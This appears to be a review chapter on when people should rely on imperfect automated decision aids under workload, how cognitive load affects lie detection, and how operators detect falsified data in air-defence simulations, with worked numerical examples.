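When the director can only take the aid's advice or go by her own judgement, she should rely on the aid if it is more likely to be right than she is at her present load, provided that both kinds of mistake are equally serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the aid is right in 85% of cases, while she is right in 90% when unhurried and 70% when busy. Over 100 decisions, always accepting the advice would be over-reliance when she is unhurried, because she would get five fewer right, but sensible when she is busy, because she would get fifteen more right.

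*Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) describes a model with the same condition, that depending on an aid improves performance when the aid does better than the unaided person. *Is it auto or manual?* reports experiments in which people judged moving dots with advice they knew to be right 70% of the time. Their own accuracy was about 95% on easy trials and 55% on hard ones, so always following the advice would have lowered their accuracy on the easy trials and raised it on the hard ones.

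Even a busy director should overrule an aid that is right 85% of the time on average in the occasional case where, on her own evidence, she has good reason to be more than 85% sure of a different answer. This assumes that there are two equally likely answers and that the aid's errors are unrelated to hers. The odds in favour of the aid's answer are then 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 to 1, and her evidence must favour the other answer by more than that. A judgement with a 90% chance of being right has odds of 9 to 1, which is enough to overrule the aid, while one with a 70% chance has odds of only 2.3 to 1.

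People tend to fall short of this standard by underusing good advice. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) compared the performance of 127 people on a signal detection task, with and without a diagnostic aid, to that of an optimal strategy. Aided performance was consistently worse than optimal, and people used the aids less efficiently as these became more useful. Someone who follows an aid more when a task gets harder may therefore still follow it too little.

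In *Automation*, students who had the aid were right only about as often as the aid itself, even though they could check it against accurate gauges.

### When checking is possible

A check is worth making when

p × v × L > C

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, v is the chance that a check corrects it, L is the loss from the error, and C is the cost of checking, including the harm to other tasks. Load can lower v and raise C. The table uses invented numbers, with p = 0.15 and L = 10, and takes the director's unaided accuracy from the earlier example.

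| | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a check corrects an error (v) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Expected saving from a check (p × v × L) | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Cost of a check (C) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Expected loss if she accepts unchecked | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Expected loss if she checks, including C | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Expected loss if she works unaided, before the extra effort | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The director should check the aid's advice at low load and accept it unchecked at high load. Rearranging the rule shows that checking is worthwhile when the error rate exceeds C / (v × L), which is 7.5% at low load and 25% at high load. At high load, an error rate of 15% justifies a check only if the loss from an error would exceed about 17. When busy, she should still check the few recommendations that could lose her a base, particularly if an opponent may have chosen where the aid fails.

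The rule leaves out the harm a check can do. A hurried check may lead the director to reject sound advice. If this happens with probability u, the saving shrinks by (1 − p) × u × L. With u = 0.05, the high-load saving falls from 0.6 to about 0.18, so the check would hardly be worth making even if it took almost no time.

*Transparent Automated Advice* describes some models of display monitoring that have a similar form, in which people attend to information according to its expected value and the effort needed to get it. It is harder to establish whether people get this balance right, because experiments seldom measure v. The life-support experiments of Manzey and colleagues allow a rough upper limit on v. In the first, 11 students completed the check and still followed the wrong diagnosis, while 24 caught it. Even if all 24 had completed the check, it would have worked for only 24 of the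 35 who completed it, or 69%. The same calculation gives 94% for the second experiment. Neither figure measures how far v falls when people are busy.

### The Air Force result by this standard

In Daly's study, participants who had been warned accepted 42% of the aid's advice at low load and 62% at high load, although the aid was the same. The low-load group may therefore have relied on it too little, and the extra aircraft may have brought reliance closer to an appropriate level.

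It would be unfair to judge the participants only by what Daly knew. But even if they took the warning to mean that 15 recommendations in 100 were wrong, that hardly justified accepting only 42. A participant who caught 80% of the wrong recommendations would reject 12. To leave 58 unaccepted, the same participant would also have to not accept 46 of the 85 correct ones.

This might have done little harm. Some recommendations expired unread, and others may have duplicated orders the participant had already given by hand. Participants with few aircraft may also have directed them by hand about as well as the aid could, in which case rejecting sound advice meant only a few extra clicks.

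The simulator's unreported scores would help settle whether reliance was too high or too low, but they would need to be compared, at each load, with the score of people working without the aid and the score from accepting every recommendation. If accepting every recommendation beat the warned participants at both loads, they relied on the aid too little, and those under high load were probably closer to the best policy. If people without the aid did just as well at low load, the low-load group lost nothing by rejecting it.

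Detecting over-reliance would require a new experiment in which some recommendations are wrong. It would have to log which recommendations people accepted, rejected or let expire, and when they opened the reasoning behind each one. An experimenter could then estimate v and C at each load instead of inventing them.

### False alarms, misses and first failures

The chance that advice is wrong depends on what the aid has just done. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, had 140 people operate a simulated farm vehicle for an hour. They did a tracking task by hand while an aid warned them of deer ahead. They could look out of the window by holding down the spacebar, but this disabled the tracking controls.

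The hour consisted of 240 periods of 15 seconds, and the aid was wrong in 11 of them, which made it 95.4% reliable. For some participants, ten of the errors were false alarms and one was a missed deer. For the others, ten were missed deer and one was a false alarm. The counts imply very different reasons to look:

| Most common error | Alarms that were false | Silent periods that hid a deer |
|---|---|---|
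| False alarm | 10 of 60 | 1 of 180 |
| Missed deer | 1 of 51 | 10 of 189 |

People adjusted in the right direction. Those who got mostly false alarms looked out more during alarms, and those whose aid mostly missed deer looked out more when it was silent. Among younger adults whose aid erred throughout the hour, the difference during alarms took about 30 minutes to appear.

The adjustment made people likely to miss the uncommon error. Only 17 of the 140 people (12%) caught it, whereas 54% of the other errors were caught. However, to be sure of catching the single missed deer, people who got mostly false alarms would have had to look out in all 180 silent periods, so even sensible checking would usually have failed to catch it.

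Most of the same participants underestimated the aid's overall reliability. Trust and estimated reliability were lowest when all the errors came in the second half hour. At the low load in the invented example, the checking rule justifies checking only if the error rate is above 7.5%. A person who believes this aid is wrong 15% of the time will therefore check it, even though its true error rate is 4.6%.

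A first failure can also reduce reliance too much. Sanchez tested the idea that an error damages reliance more after a long faultless run, because the run raises expectations. People looked out noticeably more after the first error if the aid had worked perfectly for 30 minutes. The effect was less clear in the other groups, where many people had been cautious from the first minute. One error after 120 faultless periods still suggests an error rate below 1%, so a large increase in checking is hard to justify unless the failure is a sign that something has changed.

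The aid's misses reduced overall reliance more than its false alarms did, and people whose aid mostly missed deer also did worse at tracking. The aid was silent for about three-quarters of the hour, and they had to keep watching for deer during that time. Sanchez expects the reverse in a system that raises alarms often, where false alarms would interrupt the other work more.

False alarms can also lead people to ignore alarms altogether. If an alarm system is right in 75% of dangerous cases and 75% of safe ones, and one case in twenty is dangerous, only 14% of its alarms will be true. In *Behavioural Implications of Alarm Mistrust as a Function of Task Workload*, Bliss and Dunn (2000) found that people who had reason to doubt an alarm responded to it less well as their main task became more demanding.

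Daly's busy participants, by contrast, acted on more of the doubtful advice. Accepting a recommendation saved them work, whereas responding to an alarm adds to it. Load may push people towards whichever response takes less effort, which would mean over-reliance on some systems and under-reliance on others.

### The reliability below which an aid stops helping

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than no aid. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) puts the threshold at around 75% and gives the equivalent sensitivity as d′ = 1.35. An aid has this sensitivity if it catches 75% of real problems and raises false alarms in 25% of safe cases, since z(0.75) − z(0.25) = 1.35.

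According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, people depend less on an aid as it gets worse, but perhaps not enough. When the aid's reliability is below the threshold, they may keep using advice they would do better to ignore. With an aid more reliable than they are, they do better than they would alone but worse than if they depended on it completely. The same people could therefore rely too much on a poor aid and too little on a good one.

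A single reliability threshold is doubtful as a general rule because it ignores how accurate people are without the aid. In the dot experiments, 70% reliability was far below people's own accuracy on easy trials and well above it on hard ones. A pooled estimate averages over the tasks and loads that researchers happened to study.

It also depends on how one counts errors. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, later did a meta-analysis to find out whether there is a valid criterion for judging its Conflict Probe, which predicts when aircraft will come too close together. The probe can appear very accurate or very inaccurate, depending on the method of analysis. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose ten of 1,000 pairs of aircraft are in real conflict. A probe that catches eight of the conflicts and raises 40 false alarms classifies 95.8% of the pairs correctly, but only 17%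 of its alerts are true.

An aid below the threshold may do the most harm on difficult tasks. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) reports that people were more likely to seek an aid's help on these tasks and were more influenced by it, so an unreliable aid could become a hindrance. The first rule would often favour seeking help on difficult tasks because people's own accuracy is low, but doing so is a mistake when the aid's accuracy is even lower.

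### Confidence in oneself and other aids nearby

To apply the first rule, people need to estimate their own accuracy as well as the aid's. Lee and Moray (1994) found that operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant tended to use automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. A person can therefore start to rely on an aid without trusting it more, if their confidence in their own performance falls.

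This offers another explanation of Daly's result. His busy participants may have relied on the aid more because they correctly noticed their own limits and were less confident that they could direct so many aircraft by hand. Daly did not measure self-confidence, so his data also fit the simpler explanation that they only wanted to save clicks.

Self-confidence can be wrong too. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, told people how accurate an algorithm was and gave them training and feedback so they could assess their own accuracy. Across three experiments, comparing the two encouraged selective reliance, in which people used the algorithm for some decisions and not for others. Under load, though, the comparison would help only if the feedback came from work at that load, because a director who learned her accuracy in a quiet session would overrate herself in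 a busy one.

When people use two decision aids, one can distort how they judge the other. In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, Ross (2008) had people work with two teammates in a simulated search of an office building by unmanned ground vehicles. Participants adjusted their trust and reliance to each teammate's actual reliability, but when the two differed in reliability, each also affected how participants judged and used the other. The size and direction of this bias depended on whether participants believed they were working with two humans, two similar robots or two different robots.

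In Lee and See's terms, this is a failure of specificity. People who distrust a good aid because they use it alongside a poor one will check it too often or ignore it, and people who trust a poor aid because they use it alongside a better one will check it too little. Ross also found that people were less likely to agree with a human teammate who had just made an obvious error than with a robot that had made the same error.

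### Adviser or direct influence

Two people can accept the same share of an aid's advice but use it differently. One may take the advice as a reason to examine the opposite answer more closely, while the other may count the advice itself as evidence. Their choices and response times can help distinguish these two uses.

Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated decision aids*, had people judge whether pairs of aircraft would come too close together, with and without advice. The team, which included Loft, analysed the responses with an evidence-accumulation model. In this model, the answers "conflict" and "no conflict" race each other. Evidence for each builds up from a starting point at its own rate, and the first to reach its threshold becomes the response:

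response time = t₀ + (threshold − starting point) / rate

where t₀ covers seeing the display and pressing the key. The starting points and rates vary from one decision to the next, which is how the model accounts for errors.

Advice can change the rates of evidence accumulation in two ways (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026, *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*). Excitation raises the rate for the answer that the aid recommends, while inhibition lowers the rate for the other answer. With inhibition alone, the aid acts as an adviser, because the evidence that reaches the threshold must still come from the person's own view of the aircraft. With excitation, the advice supplies some of that evidence.

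Suppose two aircraft are in conflict and the aid wrongly reports that they are not. The rates below are invented. Both answers start at 0 and have a threshold of 1, and this example omits t₀ and random variation.

| Use of the advice | Rate for "conflict" | Rate for "no conflict" | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.7 | "Conflict" after 1.00 second |
| Inhibition of 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | "Conflict" after 1.25 seconds |
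| Excitation of 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | "No conflict" after 0.91 seconds |

Inhibition makes the person slower to answer correctly. If it is strong, it could delay the right answer so much that the person gives the wrong one instead. Excitation leads the person to make a quick commission error.

Strickland and colleagues compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time. When people answered correctly despite wrong advice, they were slower than on matched decisions without an aid, as expected if the advice inhibited the correct response. People treated the 75% aid mainly as an adviser, but the 95% aid's advice contributed directly to their decisions. People who used advice more directly also tended to trust the aid more. This correlation suggests that trust could affect behaviour by changing how directly people use advice, but it does not show that trust came first.

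Direct use is not in itself over-reliance. The 2026 guide describes a general pattern in which people rely mainly on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and start to use excitation when it is more reliable. This roughly follows the first rule. The drawback is that when an excellent aid is wrong, the person may answer before enough contrary evidence has built up.

The guide reanalyses an experiment by Boag, Strickland and others in which people sometimes also had to remember to give a special response to aircraft with certain call signs. Direct use of the advice was lower with this extra task (Bayes factor 14.88 for the difference), whereas it should have been higher if load simply made people rely more on advice. Inhibition remained. The drop in direct use is less certain than the Bayes factor suggests, because even without the extra task the evidence slightly favoured no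 direct use at all (Bayes factor 0.43 for excitation).

The researchers consider the change a sensible adaptation. People who rushed to answer because of the advice could respond before they noticed the call sign, so the extra duty gave them a reason to wait, unlike the extra aircraft in Daly's study, which gave participants a reason to hurry.

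## Detecting lies while doing something else

The weapons director also gets information from people, some of whom may lie. When a pilot reports by radio that an area is clear, the director must decide without a recommendation whether to believe the report, while also directing other aircraft.

Most research on load and lying puts the load on the suspected liar, so it addresses a different problem from the director's. An interviewer may ask someone to tell a story in reverse order, keep eye contact or answer unexpected questions, hoping that the extra effort will hinder liars more than truth-tellers. Neequaye (2023), in *A Metatheoretical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection*, examined seven justifications for this method and found that their strength varies and remains unknown.

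### How well people detect lies with nothing else to do

Even observers who can give a speaker their full attention do little better than chance at telling lies from truths. *The Effect of the Interviewer's Cognitive Load on the Quality of the Forensic Interview* (Giorgianni, Vrij and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2006 meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo that covered 24,483 judges. On average, these judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

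Truth bias alone can produce a gap like this. In the invented example below, a listener cannot tell lies from truths at all but believes 80% of what she hears.

| | Believed | Judged a lie | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 truths | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 50 lies | 40 | 10 | 20% |

She is right half of the time overall, but she would seem perceptive in a study that tested her only on true messages. If 90 of the 100 messages were true, she would be right 74 times with the same habits.

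With lies as the signal, Bond and DePaulo's averages give a hit rate of 0.47 and a false-alarm rate of 0.39. That makes d′ about 0.20 and c about 0.18, so the judges had very little sensitivity and were slightly reluctant to call a message a lie. They believed about 57% of messages when half were true. This is a bias toward belief in the laboratory, but outside it, where most messages are honest, believing only 57% would be far too suspicious. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, describe a similar theory by Street, in which people without reliable cues make an educated guess based on how honest most communication is.

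People may also give data on a screen the benefit of the doubt, and software that flags likely lies raises the usual problems of relying on an aid. The dual-task experiments on lie detection involve neither on-screen data nor such software.

### Why load might hurt, and why it might not

*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) gives the main reason to expect load to impair lie detection. It draws on Spinoza's idea that people believe a statement in the act of understanding it, and that any rejection comes in a second step that takes effort. Load that interrupts the second step should leave people believing falsehoods. On Descartes's rival view, people first understand a statement and then either accept or reject it, so an interruption should affect truths and falsehoods alike.

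In their first experiment, 35 students learned what they thought were Hopi words. A statement such as "A twyrin is a doctor" appeared for eight seconds, usually followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone sounded just after this word, and the student had to press a button quickly. Later, the students had to say whether each statement had been true, false, unlabelled or never shown.

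| Statement | Called true | Called false | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, no interruption | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| True, interrupted | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| False, no interruption | 55% − 34% = 21% | 55% | 24% |
| False, interrupted | 33% | 35% | 32% |

Without an interruption, students called false statements false 55% of the time and true 21% of the time. After an interruption, they gave the two answers about equally often. Interruptions hardly changed their memory for true statements. When students wrongly claimed to remember a new statement, they called it false more often than true, so they were not simply guessing "true" when unsure. Each student saw only two interrupted false statements, so the percentages are rough.

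In a follow-up, *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), load led people to believe false information about a criminal defendant and to use it when choosing a sentence. Time pressure similarly affected how much people liked a student they had read about.

The effect may depend on what a falsehood implies. Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor gives a student nothing to remember instead. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, repeated the experiment with 20 students and statements about people in photographs. Interruption made students worse at remembering that a statement was false when its denial was uninformative, as with "this person drinks tea for breakfast", but not when its denial was informative, as with "this person owns a television", which suggests someone unusual if it is false. Denying a report that an area is clear is also informative, since it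 means that enemy aircraft are there.

These experiments also differ from lie detection because the experimenters told participants which statements were false, whereas someone listening to a liar has to discover the falsehood first. In the experiments, load interfered with storing that correction.

The opposite prediction is based on the poor cues people use to detect lies. Many people expect liars to look away or fidget, but such visible behaviour is only weakly related to lying. An observer too busy to look for these signs might detect lies just as well, or even better. In *Are intuitive responses more accurate at detecting deception than deliberative responses?*, Albrechtsen predicted that people who did a second task while watching a statement would detect deception better than people who only watched.

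Five experiments in *Unconscious processes improve lie detection* (Reinhard, Greifeneder and Scharmach, 2013) seem to support this view. Judges did better when the researchers kept them from deliberating than when they deliberated or answered at once. The benefit therefore came from a delay before the judgement, so the experiments provide little evidence about observers who are busy while the person is still speaking.

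### Observers with a second task

Two sets of experiments from 2023 gave observers extra mental work during the messages and reached opposite results. In *Dual-task interference and its influence on deception detection and memory*, Blake (2023) assigned 185 students to judge messages with no extra task or with one of five: monitoring, memory, planning, motor or visual. Students with the memory or planning task were significantly less accurate than those without an extra task. The memory group also reported a higher load and did worse on a recognition test, which suggests that they took in less of the material. Differences in how students made their decisions did not explain the lower accuracy.

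Wielgopolan and Imbir (2023) found in *Cognitive Load and Deception Detection Performance* that load made people more accurate at detecting lies. Participants watched videos of people lying or telling the truth. Some did an N-back task at the same time, checking whether each item matched the one N steps earlier. In the first experiment, people with a 3-back task were more accurate than those who only watched and those who explained their reasoning after each video. In the second, the 3-back and 5-back groups both did better than the 1-back group and the group with no task. Some people may have given up on the 5-back task, which is very hard, but that wouldn't explain the group's higher accuracy, because people who gave up should have done only as well as those with no task.

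Blake's memory task lowered accuracy and the N-back is also a memory task, so the type of load does not readily explain the disagreement. Differences between the messages might explain it, because distraction improves accuracy when it keeps an observer from noticing a speaker's misleading manner but lowers it when the observer misses words that reveal the lie. One of the results could also be due to chance.

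Hamel (2007), in *The Effect of Relevant and Irrelevant Cognitive Effort on Deception Detection Ability*, found that accuracy varied widely between messages. In the study, 104 students judged ten short recordings, half of them deceptive, from discussions about surviving in a desert. They were right 87% of the time about one truthful statement and 38% of the time about another.

Hamel expected load to help people detect lies if it concerned the subject of the lies. One group first read a difficult text about desert survival, and another read an equally difficult text about desert plants and animals. Both groups also had to memorise five of the statements they judged. A third group memorised five three-digit numbers, and a fourth had no extra task. The sensitivity and bias figures below are approximate because they come from the group averages.

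| Extra task | Rated effort | Truths correct | Lies correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival text, memorise statements | 5.10 | 65% | 60% | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Plants and animals text, memorise statements | 4.66 | 63% | 54% | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Memorise numbers | 4.83 | 66% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| None | 4.06 | 59% | 57% | 0.40 | 0.03 |

The extra tasks raised rated effort, but accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The students with no extra task had the lowest overall score. Together, the three groups with an extra task caught about one percentage point more of the lies than the group without one, with a 95% interval from roughly 8 points fewer to 10 points more. A drop as large as the 20 points in the Hopi experiment is therefore unlikely for these recordings.

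Hamel's load was mild, however, and did not always compete with listening. Students in both reading groups had to remember the statements they were judging, so even the group with the irrelevant text had a reason to listen closely, whereas the director's other aircraft give her no such reason to listen to the radio.

### What the observer can see and hear

Giorgianni and colleagues varied load by giving some participants more to take in. The 120 participants played police officers, and each judged one interview, either from audio alone or from video with sound. All six interviewees had carried out a mock secret mission, and three of them lied about it.

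| Interview | Truths correct | Lies correct | Overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 53% | 70% | 62% | 0.61 | −0.22 |
| Video with sound | 20% | 50% | 35% | −0.84 | −0.42 |

The participants were more inclined to answer "lie" than people usually are, so c is negative in both rows. Sensitivity was also negative among those who saw the video, because they called 80% of the truth-tellers liars but only 50% of the actual liars.

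Load alone cannot easily explain a sensitivity below zero. Someone too busy to take in a message should move towards guessing, which gives a sensitivity of zero. Sensitivity falls below zero when an observer responds to a misleading cue. The other measures also show little sign of overload. Participants who saw the video rated their load no higher than the others did and recalled about the same share of the details, although they proposed fewer follow-up questions.

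Misleading visual cues fit the result better. Among people who saw the video, those who judged by the amount of detail or by speech disturbances tended to be more accurate, while no visual cue predicted accuracy. But only three truth-tellers appeared in the experiment, and one or two who happened to look nervous could have produced much of the effect. Bond and DePaulo found 54% accuracy both with sound alone and with video and sound.

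*Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate* also found that merely seeing the speaker did no harm. In its three studies, people told to judge messages only by their level of detail did better than people without this guidance. The rule lost some of its benefit when truth-tellers looked away and liars kept eye contact. A single rule about content might suit a busy observer, but these studies did not test it under load.

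Some cues do carry information that a busy observer could miss. Brennan and Hutchison (2025), in *Reaction Time as an Actual and a Perceived Cue to Deception*, filmed students as they answered short questions about themselves, truthfully or not, while remembering the positions of dots. Three research assistants, who had no extra task, later judged the recordings.

| Experiment | Speaker's load | Delay before truths | Delay before lies | Difference |
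|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 75 speakers | Low | 1.09 s | 1.27 s | 0.18 s |
| First, 75 speakers | High | 0.94 s | 1.29 s | 0.35 s |
| Second, 155 speakers | Low | 1.63 s | 2.09 s | 0.46 s |
| Second, 155 speakers | High | 1.67 s | 2.10 s | 0.44 s |

Speakers took longer to lie than to tell the truth in both experiments. Load widened this difference only in the first, where speakers told the truth sooner but took as long as before to lie. In the second experiment, the assistants' d′ was higher for speakers who were slow to lie and lower for speakers who were slow to tell the truth. In the first, this pattern appeared only under high load. The assistants seem to have treated hesitation as a sign of lying, which helped them when speakers hesitated before lying but misled them when speakers hesitated before telling the truth.

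The delays explained only 5% to 9% of the differences in d′ where the relationship was reliable. They had no clear relationship with the assistants' response bias in the first experiment. Still, a difference of less than half a second is easy to miss while doing something else. If a second task makes observers miss hesitation as well as gaze and gestures, it will help or harm them depending on which cues they would otherwise have used.

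Observers may also have to judge whether a recording is fabricated, instead of whether a speaker is lying. Liu (2026), in *Human Cognitive Processing Strategies in the Detection of AI-Generated Synthetic Media*, briefly trained 57 students to spot fakes, then showed them four news items, four images and four videos, half of each kind manipulated. The students correctly judged about 72% of the news items, 68% of the images and 74% of the videos. They spent an average of 32 seconds on each news item, 14 on each image and 12 on each video.

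Liu takes the longer times as a sign of higher cognitive load, and the quick, accurate judgements of video as evidence that intuition can work well. But an article takes time to read even when it is easy to judge, and Liu neither varied load nor measured it separately. The differences in accuracy are also small for a test with four items of each kind. The results therefore do not show how a second task would affect the detection of fakes.

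### Does distrust help?

Countering truth bias with distrust can make judgements worse. In two studies in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel and colleagues, 2020), participants watched videos of people lying or telling the truth. Some participants squinted, to induce distrust, and others rounded their eyes, to induce trust. Distrust lowered accuracy, especially for truths, partly because distrustful participants relied more on false beliefs about how liars behave.

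According to Stel and van Dijk, the communication researcher Timothy Levine accepts that distrust hampers judgement but doubts that false beliefs about cues explain why distrustful participants scored below chance. Levine argues that most of the cues they mentioned are merely useless, and that relying on a useless cue should reduce accuracy to chance, not below it. Stel and van Dijk reply that one cue, more hand movement, actually suggests truthfulness, and that 27.8% of participants mentioned it. They add that the false beliefs explained only part of the effect and that the videos showed only non-verbal behaviour, with few useful cues. The hand-movement cue could have contributed to the below-chance accuracy, but it seems unlikely to account for all of it because only about a quarter of participants mentioned it.

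The disagreement also concerns what earlier studies measured. Levine points to research in which suspicion made people worse at recognising truths and better at recognising lies. Stel and van Dijk answer that other studies of suspicion found different results or little effect. They also distinguish suspicion, which is uncertainty about someone's motives, from distrust, which is the expectation that those motives are bad.

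*Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way* reviews more hopeful evidence that people can reject false information successfully and spontaneously. The two positions may be compatible. People who know something about the subject can check a claim against that knowledge, but people who see only a stranger's gestures have little information to judge by, even if they are distrustful.

If distrust only shifts response bias, its value depends on how common lies are. The table is based on Bond and DePaulo's averages. Sensitivity stays at their value of 0.20, but distrust is assumed to make people call 60% of truths lies.

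| | Truths correct | Lies correct | Overall if half are lies | Overall if one in ten is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual bias | 61% | 47% | 54% | 60% |
| Distrust | 40% | 68% | 54% | 43% |

If ten of 100 reports were lies, a distrustful director would catch about two more lies and reject about 19 more honest reports. That could be worthwhile if she might lose a base by missing a lie and could quickly check each report she doubted. If she has many aircraft to direct, she may not have time to check 19 more honest reports.

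## False data and attacked systems

A weapons director who receives false data has no speaker to question, and a false entry looks like all the others. Network security gives her limited protection. Autrey (2001) explains in *The Effect of Contextual-Based Training on Artifact-Based Deception Detection* that firewalls and intrusion detectors control who enters a network and may confirm that data arrive intact, but do not examine what the data mean. Once a false entry is in the system, only the people who use the system are likely to notice it.

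### Why average reliability misleads

Ordinary faults, such as a worn sensor, usually have little to do with how busy the director is, but an opponent can time an attack for when she is least likely to check. In the invented example below, 15 of the aid's next 100 recommendations are wrong, and 20 of the 100 arrive during a busy period.

| | Errors fall at random | An opponent picks the busy period |
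|---|---|---|
| Wrong among the 20 busy-period recommendations | 3 | 15 |
| Reliability in the busy period | 85% | 25% |
| Reliability the rest of the time | 85% | 100% |

The aid's overall reliability is 85% in both cases. With the figures from the earlier example of the checking rule, a check at high load is worth making only if the error rate exceeds 25%. If the faults are random, the director should therefore accept the busy-period recommendations unchecked. If an opponent is causing the errors, she should check them, even hurriedly, because 75% are wrong. She would not discover this by checking only when she had time, because every recommendation she checked would be right, giving her more reason to trust the aid just before the next busy period.

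Falsification is also rare in most systems, so people learn little about it from experience. Someone who has checked 300 entries and found none false can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, provided that the next entry is like the earlier ones. It may not be if an opponent has been waiting to falsify data until people trust the system.

False data may also look more normal than faulty data, because a forger will try to supply a plausible value, whereas a broken sensor can freeze or show an impossible one. Autrey draws on information manipulation theory, which the communication researcher McCornack proposed in 1992 to describe deceptive messages. According to the theory, listeners expect a message to be true, relevant and clear and to contain the right amount of information, and a deceiver secretly violates at least one of these expectations. On the director's display,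 a hostile aircraft with a friendly label violates the expectation of truth, and an aircraft that someone has deleted violates the expectation of the right amount of information.

### Truth bias toward computer data

The idea that people have a truth bias toward computers comes from research on couples. As Autrey recounts, McCornack and Parks found in 1986 that partners became worse at detecting each other's lies as their relationship developed. They grew more confident that they could judge each other, and so presumed honesty more readily. Biros extended this idea to information systems in 1998. *The Effect of External Safeguards on Human-Information System Trust* (Fields, 2001) calls this "artifact truth bias", where an artifact is a system that produces information. People who trust such a system tend to believe what it shows without verifying it.

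In Autrey's account of the 1998 study, participants generally trusted the data and were easy to deceive. Experience and suspicion improved their detection of false data, but training did not.

*Inside the Fence* (Biros, George and Zmud, 2005) later reported a field experiment on ways to make decision makers aware that someone might have manipulated their data. Even the best detectors found only 25% of the manipulated data. The most effective approach combined warnings with training just before the task, but it also produced more false alarms.

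A detection rate of 25% alone does not demonstrate a truth bias. If people wrongly objected to 5% of the sound data, their d′ would be 0.97 and their c would be 1.16, meaning they had some ability to spot false data but were very reluctant to report it. If they wrongly objected to 20%, d′ would be only 0.17 and c would be 0.76, meaning they could hardly tell false data from sound data. A warning might help considerably in the first case by making people readier to object. In the second case, if false and sound data were equally common, it would add almost as many false alarms as detections.

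The comparison with couples also has a weakness. If a database has been right thousands of times, that record is good evidence that its next entry is right, so believing the entry may be sensible and still leave a person open to deception. To demonstrate a bias, an experimenter would have to show that people kept believing the data after they had good reason to doubt it.

### Too much data to compare

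Autrey gave her participants such a reason by telling them that an enemy might manipulate their information. The participants, 32 graduate students at the Air Force Institute of Technology, played air defence commanders in two 20-minute simulator sessions. They identified aircraft using data from their radars and a wider network, then decided which to shoot down. Autrey asked them to press a button whenever they noticed a discrepancy.

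Between the sessions, some students learned to look for contradictions, such as a radar and the network giving different flight details for the same aircraft. Others learned to count messages, since an aircraft should generate one to three. A third group learned both methods, and a control group had no training. Autrey scored students by the percentage of accurate discrepancies they reported, which appears to mean the share of the planted discrepancies they found.

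| Training between sessions | Students | Score, first session | Score, second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions and message counts | 7 | 21.6% | 17.3% |
| Contradictions | 9 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Message counts | 8 | 19.5% | 28.0% |
| None | 8 | 15.6% | 23.2% |
| Everyone | 32 | 15.7% | 18.8% |

These scores are low even though false information was common. In the first session, 21 of the 43 aircraft had a discrepancy, and in the second, 16 of 32 did. The average student found about three in each session. Rarity cannot explain the misses. In real use, a long run of sound data makes falsification hard to expect, but people may do badly at this task even without one.

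None of the trained groups did reliably better than the control group. In the second session, students who had learned to count messages did significantly better than those who had learned to look for contradictions. Autrey suggests that a missing or extra message is easier to notice than a contradiction, which requires comparing the contents of two messages. This explanation is plausible, but the students who learned to look for contradictions also had the lowest average before training, and it stayed at 7.6%.

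Autrey suspects that the training added to the mental workload of students who already had too much to do. The unchanged score does little to support this explanation, and she did not vary or measure workload. Students also answered only a little over half of the questions about the training correctly, so many had not absorbed it.

Low scores did not always mean students had missed the discrepancy. Some did not understand what the button was for. Others stopped pressing it because nothing happened, and assumed it was broken. The scores could therefore understate how much students noticed. An operator who sees false data but doesn't report it may still act correctly.

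The simulator also gave students an easier way to identify hostile aircraft. They lost a point for every second that a hostile aircraft spent in their airspace, and many watched the score instead of comparing messages. If the score dropped, the aircraft was hostile, whatever its label. The supposed enemy could not alter the score, but real operators would not have one.

### Asking another crew

For his first experiment, Fields recruited 56 AWACS operators, who had far more relevant experience than the students in the other theses from the same institute. They controlled unmanned combat aircraft and had to stop hostile aircraft from entering protected airspace. When an unmanned aircraft came close enough to another aircraft, the computer labelled the other aircraft friendly or hostile. An operator who doubted a label could message an AWACS crew, played by the experimenter, and learn the aircraft's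 true identity.

Fields told the operators that the computer was 100% accurate but that its data travelled over a network an enemy might attack. A separate unit, the Network Security Force, protected this network. Fields described the unit as 90% effective to half of the groups and as 60% effective to the other half. Five minutes into the simulation, all the operators received a message that someone had tried to attack the network. Two more aircraft appeared about ten seconds later. For two of the four groups, the labels on these aircraft were false, so that a friendly aircraft looked hostile and a hostile one looked friendly.

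Of the 23 operators whose responses Fields describes, 20 (87%) made a commission error by shooting down the friendly aircraft, seconds after a warning and with a reliable check available. The other three suspected the aircraft's label and asked the AWACS crew about it.

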